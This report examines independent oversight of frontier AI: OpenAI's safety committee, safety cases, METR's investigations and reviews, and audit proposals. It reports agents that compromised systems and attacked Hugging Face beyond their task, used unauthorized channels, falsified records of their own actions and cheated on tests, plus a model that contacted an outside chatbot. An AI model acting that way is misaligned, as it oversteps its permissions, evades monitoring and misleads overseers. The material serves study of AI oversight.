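The move from the first stage to the second matters most for safety inside the company. A model in internal use can reach the internet, staff messages on Slack and OpenAI's source code, so one that misbehaves could damage the systems meant to control it. Before the move, staff test whether the model gets around restrictions and whether they can monitor its reasoning. They also replay records of past work by the company's coding assistant to see how the new model would have acted.

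The new rules also introduce safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI can stop training or hold back a release. Reviewers usually look for signs of danger in test results and approve the model if they find none, but a safety case has to give positive reasons to believe the model is safe. A missing test that might go unnoticed in a list of results therefore counts against the model in a safety case.

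Seven weeks earlier, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. The company wanted some structured safety document before it continued any major run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

The obvious weakness is who judges the argument. OpenAI's staff write it, and other people at OpenAI review it. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decision, and the board's committee oversees the process. For the most capable models, outside organizations run tests before public release, but they supply evidence and do not decide whether the argument is good enough. (Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, had co-led its work on safety cases.)

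If a safety case relies on monitoring to detect a model's attempt to leave its isolated system, a skeptical reader would ask how quickly somebody would act on the alarm. In September 2026, a research model at OpenAI sent questions to an outside chatbot through a gap in the company's network settings. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work continued for two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That removes most of the technical delay, but a person who is unsure whether the alarm is real can still take two hours to give the order.

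### Putting the four tests to OpenAI's committee

The members of the review committee come from the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. This arrangement is formally strong because the nonprofit can remove the company's directors, while the company cannot remove the nonprofit's. However, the two boards share most of their members, so a member who delays a model on behalf of the nonprofit may have to explain the lost revenue at the company's next board meeting. Under the restructuring agreements, the directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety, but nobody can check whether those interests influenced their thinking.

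Not For Private Gain points out that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, each run a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. Neither is known to sit on the committee.

The company must supply the nonprofit with staff and resources at no charge. The nonprofit also owns a stake in the company worth close to $200 billion, so a decision that lowered OpenAI's value by 1% would cost the nonprofit about $2 billion. This money is for charity and does not go to the directors, but people can become very attached to money they intend to give away, and fees of only a few hundred dollars influenced Gujarat's auditors.

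**Who decides what the reviewers see?** Company leaders brief the committee on safety tests for major releases. Its members also talk regularly with the safety teams, and Kolter has a right to the information that the company's board receives about safety decisions. Members have asked for more before, but they serve part-time, and as of September 2026 there was no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. They can ask for a missing test only if they notice it is missing. It is also unclear whether anyone told the committee, before the Hugging Face break-in, about earlier failures to contain models.

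OpenAI mostly decides what the public reads about its safety. The company publishes test results when it releases a model. Any employee can propose disclosing a safety incident, and if staff disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. Kolter's committee does not publish its decisions, and the public learned about the two delays only because a court could make him answer questions.

The committee does badly on publication and has a mixed record on the other three tests, though it has much more power to block than most reviewers. The easiest improvement would be for OpenAI to publish, perhaps a year late, how many models the committee reviewed, how many it delayed and what it asked for. That would reveal few trade secrets, and the committee would be harder to ignore if its refusals eventually became public.

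### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's main rivals leave the decision even more clearly to insiders. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force for most of 2025, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough. They reported their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can elect some of its directors. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

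Anthropic's trust is more financially independent than OpenAI's committee, since its members lose nothing if the company's value falls. But under the 2025 policy, the trust received information about a release and had no vote on it. A trustee who objected could help replace directors later, but that would not affect a model already in use.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* began relying on safety cases before OpenAI did. Under the 2025 versions, DeepMind can put a model that reaches a dangerous level of ability on general release only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" finds the safety case adequate. The bodies it has named are internal councils of DeepMind and Google. Such a council has a clear question to decide and the power to block general release, which is a more precise role than "oversight". But every member may work for the company that wants to release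 the model.

These documents describe what each company plans to do. Only OpenAI's committee is publicly known to have delayed a model, and we know this because of a lawsuit. The other two companies may have delayed models just as often.

### Would a second committee have decided the same?

No published study appears to have had two release committees review the same model, so nobody knows how consistent their decisions are, or whether a model that OpenAI's committee approved would have passed at Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

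Kolter's testimony gives a small hint about consistency. If the company's leadership was ready to release the two models that the committee formally delayed, two groups disagreed at least twice about much the same evidence. This doesn't measure consistency, because the committee knew what the company wanted and we don't know how many models it reviewed in total.

Companies could properly compare the decisions of two committees by using the files of retired models, which contain fewer valuable secrets. Each committee would receive the same test results and safety case, but not the original decision, and would write down its verdict, its reasons and any conditions.

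Comparing only verdicts would reveal little, because refusals are probably rare, and when they are, a single file can change kappa a lot. If two committees each refused three of 30 files, kappa would be 0.26 if they had one refusal in common and 0.63 if they had two. Comparing the conditions they set would reveal more, since two committees could both approve a model while only one required its internet access to be removed.

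The organizers could also plant flaws in some of the files, for example by deleting a test of whether the model can evade monitoring or by inserting a claim that the results do not support. A committee that usually sees only the company's best case for a model might never have had to find such a flaw, and this exercise would safely test whether it can.

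## Outside reviewers working on a company's terms

An AI company can make its safety claims more credible by inviting outsiders to check them. But the outsiders need the company's private records, and the company can set conditions on access. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, has accepted such conditions from several companies and described them in unusual detail.

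### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face break-in happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was running hundreds of AI agents through a cybersecurity test. The agents should have been working separately but had found a way to communicate. OpenAI asked METR to investigate how they had behaved, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published the results on August 26. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They worked on these terms:

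- The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits. The original plan was a single visit of two days.
- OpenAI set the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13.
- They took no fee, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 in free credits for using its models to analyze the evidence.
- They could describe the general scope and terms of the work. OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public.
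- They could quote no more than thirty excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning. Their private report to OpenAI had contained over 100.

OpenAI told the investigators it chose these dates because a model had first gained administrator access to an internal system on June 26, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on July 13. The dates make sense for a study of the attack itself. But OpenAI had already said in a conference talk that agents had used unauthorized message boards in training since May and had kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The investigators could examine neither, so they could not judge whether OpenAI had missed an early warning. They also could not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes.

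OpenAI also had some influence on the questions. Six of the seven resembled questions METR had already publicly proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI requested the other one, whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' misbehavior. It probably had, since the test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. That finding is useful, but it is also more comfortable for OpenAI than one about how the behavior arose in training, which the investigators had agreed not to study.

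### What the extra visits revealed

Investigators who rely on a company for their evidence need a way to find out how much is missing. Wijk and colleagues randomly sampled the messages that agents had sent one another and checked whether OpenAI had given them the record of the agent that wrote each one.

On the second visit, 15 of the 100 messages in the sample concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of the 15 to an agent whose record they had. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six, then ran the same check on a larger sample and put the traceable share at roughly 30%. OpenAI had chosen the records by searching for signs of the break-in, so the gap may have been an unintended result of a narrow search. Still, the investigators had been working with records of less than a third of the relevant activity.

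| Visit | Agents' records available | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, later about 285 | Too many gaps for confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 | A clearer account, but from a minority of the activity |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | A little over 90% of the activity on the agents' main message board |

The investigators learned only from the last batch, on their third visit, that some agents had falsified parts of the records of their own actions, so a report written after the first or second visit would have missed it. They found 96 records with clear signs of this, all of it apparently small-scale testing.

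The investigators had no power to demand the missing records. On August 3 they asked for a broader set, but offered to go ahead without it as long as they could state clearly what they had not seen. OpenAI accepted because collecting the data would have taken much longer. After the investigators' next draft described the gap, OpenAI invited them back and supplied most of what they wanted. The freedom to publish a limitation therefore partly made up for having no right to the evidence, at least with a company that cared how complete the report looked.

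About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that the investigators never got to test. OpenAI had deactivated the model and said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not rerun the test under different conditions to see what had caused the behavior.

They also had far too much to read. On the third visit, they had about 1,200 records to review in two days, or about 200 a day for each investigator, and most were extremely long. They left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators noticed no specific case of the model lying to them, but they acknowledged that they might have missed one.

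The investigators did catch one AI reader being too generous when it summarized an agent's deceptive act without making clear that the act was malicious. They then asked another AI reader about the same incident, and it answered that the original summary may have overstated the problem. The second opinion took them further from the truth. Even if the two readers had agreed, that would have meant little, because both were copies of one model.

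### A conflict of interest without a fee

The main worry here is that METR cannot do this kind of work unless companies let it in, and a company that dislikes one report can choose not to invite it back. Money is a smaller worry, because METR took no payment and used the credits for the investigation.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that they had a conflict of interest that favored a gentler report. METR depends on good relationships with companies, and the investigators knew that their report might discourage other developers from bringing in outsiders after a serious incident. They wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions.

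OpenAI had plenty of chances to ask for changes, because it commented on METR's drafts in four rounds. Its comments covered structure, emphasis, clarity and tone as well as confidential information. Some of them probably corrected real mistakes, but readers can't tell which, just as they can't with the changes of tone at Google. OpenAI published its own report on the same day, and METR had not seen it beforehand.

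METR argues that the conflict did not affect the substance of its findings, and the investigators stand by their claims and conclusions on the questions they were allowed to ask. They also describe OpenAI as very forthcoming and consider the exercise a strong precedent. The findings give METR's argument some support because they are unflattering to OpenAI. About 700 agents joined the attack, and many of them reasoned that it was outside their task, but almost all of those went ahead anyway.

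Reviewers also have a respectable reason for restraint. If companies that invite investigators always get harsher reports than companies that don't, companies will learn not to invite them. A reviewer could therefore soften a report for the public's sake as well as its own. Both motives lead to the same edits, so an outsider cannot distinguish them.

Some critics argued online that an investigation isn't independent if the investigators have no access to the main model and rely on OpenAI's own software to read the evidence. The complaint about software is serious, and METR largely concedes it, but replies that nobody could have covered so much material in the time without AI. That is true, but OpenAI had a lot of say over how much time there was. According to The Decoder, METR has acknowledged that a full investigation, including the root causes, could take weeks or months.

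The critics have a weaker case if they mean that the investigation was worthless, because it established facts that OpenAI might not have published on its own and measured its own gaps. But it could not assure readers that the gaps and the softer wording did not matter. The report opens with a statement that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI made none that were important to the report's conclusions. This statement helps, but the people who judged which redactions were important did so under pressure.

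The usual remedies for conflicts of interest caused by payment would not remove this kind of conflict. A central fund, like the one in Gujarat, would leave METR just as dependent on OpenAI's goodwill. Assigning investigators at random would do more, if the company had to accept whoever was assigned. Publishing the drafts, with secrets removed, would at least let readers see what changed.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

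Outside investigators also rely on people inside the company. Wijk and colleagues spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who explained how the company had put the data together. Their technical contact was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher. About a month after the report came out, OpenAI dismissed him along with Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

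OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. On October 9 it called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

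The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, in person but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In their open letter, Korbak and colleagues argue that nobody had done such an investigation before, that OpenAI was working out its policies as it went along, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood at the time.

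The other two cases seem to have less to do with METR. Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he took out sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also deny leaking information about a new model to the press.

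Both sides could be partly right, because an employee can share something in good faith and still break a confidentiality rule. Outsiders can't judge whether that happened here, because OpenAI has not disclosed what information the three shared, who received it or which rule it broke. When Forlini asked, OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR. The researchers also mention rumors about a memo at board level, but they say nobody at OpenAI raised it with them.

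The dismissals cannot have influenced a report that was already public, but they could affect the next one. An employee who has seen a colleague lose his job after working with METR has good reason to answer an investigator's questions cautiously, or to send every answer to a lawyer first. This would be true even if OpenAI had excellent grounds for its decision, because the remaining staff do not know what is allowed. The three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Doing so would take the company little effort and would protect confidential information better than leaving people to guess.

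They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to stop working with METR or restrict what auditors can see. In September, Sam Altman had publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, but such access is much less useful if employees are afraid to talk.

### A report the companies could not block

Earlier in 2026, METR had worked on better terms in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down.

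Each company let METR use its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and shared private information about how it used and monitored them. The process then had three steps:

1. METR wrote a private report for each company.
2. The company decided which of its private information METR could disclose.
3. METR wrote a single public report, which the companies had no right to approve.

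The companies received a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. The companies had much less influence over the text than OpenAI had in August, when it commented on successive drafts. This may be partly because a report on four companies gives each of them less to dispute.

The companies could still redact or anonymize their private information, and METR mentioned this only where it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. They could also leave at any time before approving their information, and METR would not reveal that they had taken part. A fifth company could therefore have joined, disliked what METR was finding and withdrawn without readers knowing, and the American studies of hospital review boards had the same limitation.

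METR also admits that it rarely fought redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". Any careful editor would cut a claim like that, but METR doesn't say whether it cut flattering claims just as readily.

METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This is a loss for anyone interested in consistency, because METR had just examined four developers in the same month with the same questions, and a comparison could have shown readers whose monitoring was weakest. But the companies might not have agreed to take part in a ranking, and as one reader commented on the report, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

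### A second reading of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's work for Anthropic comes closest to having two panels review the same file. Anthropic writes reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe, for example by sabotaging safety research or copying themselves out of the company's control. METR reads the full version, including passages the public doesn't see, and publishes its own assessment.

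The first of these reports covered models from the summer of 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage was very low but not fully negligible. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Its main objection was that a model might pursue bad goals by something like instinct, without writing down reasoning that would reveal them. METR considered this unlikely in a model of such limited ability, so it still accepted the report's conclusion.

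METR's questions improved the report. Anthropic's researchers look for signs of bad intent in what a model writes while it reasons, and this works only if training has not taught the model to hide such thoughts. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Over the whole process, the serious issues on METR's list fell from six to three and the minor ones from 17 to nine.

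METR also wanted to check the company's answers with employees who had not seen them, but it managed to interview only one, who broadly confirmed the answers. One interview is weak evidence, but the method is good and would be better with ten employees picked by the reviewer.

METR again agreed that the risk from a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low but not negligible. However, it found more problems with Anthropic's arguments than before. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes these problems claim by claim.

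| Model | Claims assessed | METR agreed | Mostly agreed | Uncertain | Serious problem with the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 16 | 14 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 15 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 8 |

The two rows are not quite comparable, because the 2025 figures describe a report that Anthropic had already revised, while the Opus 4.6 figures describe the original version METR received. Anthropic's later revision of the Opus 4.6 report resolved two serious issues and six minor ones. Even so, METR found a serious problem with the reasoning behind more than half of the Opus 4.6 claims and did not reject any claim.

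METR was unsure about the claim that Opus 4.6 very probably could not hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would, and METR thought Anthropic had not investigated this enough.

Another dispute concerned a small but important piece of evidence, a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Originally, three had thought this likely and two had thought it already possible, but all five changed their answers after the company followed up with them. They may have misread the question, but METR pointed out that the follow-up might have pressured them, and METR could not tell how much. The employees were also not independent, because their employer was asking them about its own product.

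METR most harshly criticized the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on whether the company's models could automate research and development. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from such automation was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey, which METR considered too small and too crudely worded to reveal much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. After allowing for Anthropic's planned changes, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

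### What three agreements are worth

Anthropic and METR therefore reached the same verdict, "low risk", on all three reports. Raw agreement is 100%, but expected chance agreement is also 100%, so kappa is undefined. Testing whether METR and Anthropic can tell a dangerous model from a safe one would require at least one report on a model that somebody considered dangerous.

The two readings were not independent either. METR knew Anthropic's answer before it started and saw drafts of the reviews by Anthropic's own staff. The parties then discussed the disputed points in private, and some objections were dropped because of information the public has not seen. This process is a sensible way to improve a report, but a poor way to measure whether a second panel would have reached the same decision alone.

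Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the Opus 4.6 review. It did not, and the only change it obtained was a rewording of one minor issue to reveal less about how it had trained the model. The veto was less dangerous because METR was allowed to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none appeared. By contrast, the companies in the four-way pilot could leave without anyone noticing. METR also published its original reviews alongside the updated ones in 2026, so readers can see which criticisms Anthropic answered. Readers cannot do this for the OpenAI investigation, because its earlier drafts remain private.

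METR and Anthropic differed in their reasons, as Goldman and Katz's review boards had in 1982. Anthropic considered the evidence in its reports sufficient, while METR relied partly on evidence from outside them. METR would have been less confident about sabotage if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. It would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion about automated research based on the original report alone, but it changed its mind because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating a key field.

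This matters when deciding whether to release a model to the public, because the reassuring evidence of weeks of uneventful public use doesn't exist yet. A committee that had only Anthropic's file on automated research and applied METR's standards might well have decided against release.

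## What independent review of a dangerous model would require

METR had inside access to OpenAI and Anthropic only because both companies granted it. A review that did not depend on a company's goodwill would need a reviewer the company had not chosen and did not pay. The reviewer would also need a right to see the evidence, freedom to publish and enough expertise, and somebody would need the power to delay the model.

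*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for such reviews. Some of its co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators. They know the work well, but their organizations would also get more of it if companies adopted the plan.

### Choosing the reviewer

An AI developer usually picks its own outside assessor and negotiates a private contract. It can therefore shop around for a lenient assessor, as companies could with commercial review boards. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts, so that every auditor gets the same minimum access, independence and right to report.

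A first set of standard terms, called AEF-1, already exists. It is recommended by the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, AVERI (the auditing institute where Miles Brundage works) and six other groups founded in December 2025. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators under AEF-1 choose their own methods, accept no payment that depends on the result, and disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. They also state who they are, what they examined, and what limits they faced on access and publication.

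Complying with AEF-1 is not very burdensome, but much of it is about disclosure. An evaluator could apparently satisfy the publication rule by disclosing that the developer controlled the redactions. The developer can also still choose the evaluator it expects to be most lenient.

Assigning auditors at random from an approved list would prevent that, as it did in the Gujarat experiment. Somebody would have to maintain the list. Brundage and colleagues suggest copying the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to supervise financial auditors. An AI version would set standards, inspect finished audits and revoke bad auditors' credentials, but it would need new laws and could take years to set up. A random draw might also assign a biology specialist to a model whose main danger is hacking. Choosing only the lead auditor at random, and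 letting that person hire specialists, would mostly solve this.

The plan also bars lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company under audit and requires everyone else on the team to disclose any they hold. A complete ban would exclude many of the people who understand the technology, because they have worked at these companies and often cannot sell private shares quickly. The compromise is reasonable, but a specialist whose shares are worth more than a year's pay could still run the most important test.

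Auditors would also have to wait before moving to a company they might audit, and company staff would have to wait before becoming auditors. The wait applies to both because an auditor who hopes for a job at OpenAI next year also has a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues don't set the length of this cooling-off period. If a long one would exclude too many people, they would let people who recently left a company do narrow technical work under a lead auditor. They admit that the lead could become a front for the former employee, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

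### Paying for the review

Even if a fee does not depend on the verdict, an auditor may want to be hired again. Rules in other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. It is hard to stay below that limit with so few clients. An auditor that worked only for six AI companies, in equal shares, would get about 17% of its income from each.

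Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, large business customers and a fund run by a regulator, but don't recommend one. They want progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. In the common-fund plan from Tech Policy Press, the Frontier Model Forum, which is the developers' own industry body, would start the fund with money from its founding members.

Insurers have a better reason to want accurate reports, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But they care only about harms they cover, and some are moving to exclude AI from their policies. Brundage and colleagues think insurance suits everyday operating risks better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Those uncertain risks are the main reason to review a dangerous model.

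Who controls the money is a much bigger problem than how much is needed. If a thorough audit of one company cost $5 million a year, auditing six would cost $30 million a year. METR alone raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026.

### Four levels of access

What an auditor can conclude depends on what the company lets them examine. An auditor with black-box access can only send a model questions and read its answers. One with white-box access can also examine the model's internal workings, including its weights (the numbers that training produces). Gray-box access is between the two.

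Brundage and colleagues use these distinctions to define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions of a model, its written reasoning and a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 |
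| AAL-2, moderate | Gray-box access, full safety cases, samples of training logs, records of decisions and interviews with staff | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Months; $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years; several million dollars a year |
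| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several separate teams | That nobody has an entirely new way to cheat or a secret flaw in well-studied cryptography | Continuous; several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that, in three weeks of testing, it found no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. After repeating some of the company's tests and reading its records, an AAL-2 auditor could also confirm that the company had followed its own release procedure.

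In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the highest level reached in current practice, and only some very recent outside assessments had reached it. Most relied on public information. Those that went further usually tested a model for dangerous abilities without examining how the company made decisions.

According to METR, its staff spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, then three weeks in October attacking OpenAI's, and found new weaknesses in both. Testing a company's internal controls is closer to AAL-2, but that level requires months rather than three weeks, and the Anthropic test covered only some of the company's systems.

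Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every developer within about a year of the state of the art, and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. Neither level would reliably catch a company that was lying. They require audit funding to come from someone other than the company only from AAL-3 up, so the audits they recommend for now could still have the conflict of interest they warn about.

### Why the higher levels are out of reach

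To rule out deception, an auditor must be confident that nobody has hidden anything important. That is very hard to prove, because an employee could switch off a safety feature in a moment or carry a model's weights out of a data center on a USB stick.

One partial remedy is compute accounting, or tracking how a company uses its computing power. If auditors could trace 97% of that power to known projects, a secret project could use at most 3%. For a company with a million chips, that is still 30,000 chips, and reliable tracking is technically difficult.

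Monitoring would also have to be continuous, because a company can change a model or its safeguards at any time. The records that would reassure an auditor are often also the most valuable to a thief. In principle, a company can use a cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof to show that a statement about its model is true without revealing the model, but these proofs still take too much computing to be practical for large systems.

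Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. One of AAL-4's assumptions now looks less safe. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades to cryptography, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. The companies did not name the algorithms. An auditor who relied on one of those algorithms to check either company's records would know less about its flaws than the company did. Upgrading to newer standards should help, but those could have undiscovered flaws too.

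### What an incident investigator needs

An investigator who arrives after something has gone wrong has to explain how it happened, which can require more access than testing a model before release. METR published a list of what this would take on July 28, 2026, about two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to be able to:

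- run every model involved and see whether it misbehaves again in similar situations;
- reconstruct the incident from complete records or the original test environment;
- interview staff; and
- use AI to search the training data for similar incidents and count them.

A more thorough investigation would include ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the model's behavior changes. If a model trained without a certain set of tasks no longer cheats, those tasks probably caused the cheating. These tests could be very expensive for a large model, since researchers would have to repeat some of the training.

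OpenAI's August investigators could not run the main model because the company had deactivated it. There is a real safety argument for deactivation, since running the model again could be dangerous and a stored copy could be stolen. But a company can deactivate a model without deleting it. After any serious incident, companies could keep an isolated copy until an outside investigation is over, as crash investigators keep the wreckage of an aircraft. One reader of the *Brief independent investigation* called for the access and editorial independence that US crash investigators have, required by law if companies won't agree.

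### The case for limiting access

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says in *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that outside assessments can confirm a company's claims and add expertise it lacks, but it recommends them only "where appropriate". Developers have several good reasons for wanting to limit such assessments.

Security is the strongest reason to limit outside reviewers' access to a dangerous model. Anyone who stole the model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards, and each outsider with access is another person thieves could target. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

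Auditors can reduce this risk by working on monitored computers at the company's offices and dividing the most sensitive material among themselves. They could also make theft less likely by finding weak points in the company's own security. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two companies have had research secrets stolen.

Evaluators also have secrets to protect, because a company that sees the test questions can train its model to pass. In August 2026, AVERI and Google ran a trial that hid the questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had earlier used secure hardware to protect both sides' secrets during an evaluation, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use. For tests of a model's abilities, such methods address much of the security argument against outside access. Auditors still need records and interviews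 to find out whether the company will release the same model it submitted and what its managers did after a bad result.

Companies also worry that an auditor who works for several of them will carry ideas from one to another. Firms considering a merger have the same problem, and often use "clean teams", whose members read confidential files but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Clean teams make audits slower and more expensive, but the practice is long established.

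Keeping up with new releases is harder. METR published its review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and summarized its tests of Opus 5.5 in September. A six-month audit that started in March would have ended with a verdict on an old model. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a finding can become misleading within days. They propose examining slow-moving matters such as management once or twice a year, reviewing each major release separately, and monitoring the fastest changes automatically. An approval would lapse after any important change to the model, but there is no agreed definition of an important change.

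The last argument is that there aren't enough qualified reviewers. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and the UK institute had over 100 technical staff. If a law suddenly required deep audits everywhere, many of the audits would be rushed.

One proposal for easing the shortage of qualified auditors is to train academics and combine AI specialists with law, accounting and security firms, under one lead auditor who is responsible for the whole result. Governments can also help through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government evaluators whose ten members include the EU, the United States and Japan. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption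 of AI. The shortage is a good reason to introduce audits gradually, but not to withhold evidence from the reviewers who are already available.

### Freedom to publish

Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would get a shorter version, and the auditor would state that it is fair. The company could correct factual errors at set points, but the auditor would keep a record of the company's comments. An arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions.

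This would add some delay and the cost of an arbitrator. Some details would also have to stay secret, because publishing a test in full can make it useless for the next model, and a test about biological weapons may contain dangerous information.

A right to publish also does little for an auditor who is afraid of being sued. A small nonprofit could be sued for far more than its budget if its report lowered a developer's share price. Brundage and colleagues propose a "safe harbor", a legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted standards. They would keep it narrow, since a broad one could leave nobody liable if an audited model caused harm.

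### Power to delay

An auditor can have some influence without a veto. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors can. This requires almost no resources and removes much of the benefit of hiding evidence. But a company willing to accept a bad report could still release the model.

Somebody therefore needs the power to stop a release, and there are good reasons to give it to a public authority rather than the auditor. The authority can hear an appeal and weigh the harm from delay, which may be large for the company and for people who would benefit from the model. The auditor can then concentrate on whether the evidence is sound.

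Inconsistent reviewers make this power more troubling because a binding decision based on one audit team's report could depend partly on luck. A second opinion before any long delay would help but would slow the process. In an emergency, the authority could order a short pause first and get the second opinion during it.

### The legal routes in December 2026

None of the laws and agreements in force gives an outside reviewer the power to block a model. The bills before the US Congress would give that power to the government.

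| Route | Status | Who reviews | Who could block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Independent evaluators, whom the developer must find | Not the evaluator |
| California and New York laws | In force or enacted | Mainly the developer itself | Not an outside reviewer |
| White House accord | Voluntary | An external auditor the company hires | Not the auditor |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Independent verification organizations | The federal government |
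| MONITOR Act | Bill | Independent verification organizations | The federal government, which must approve each release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary |

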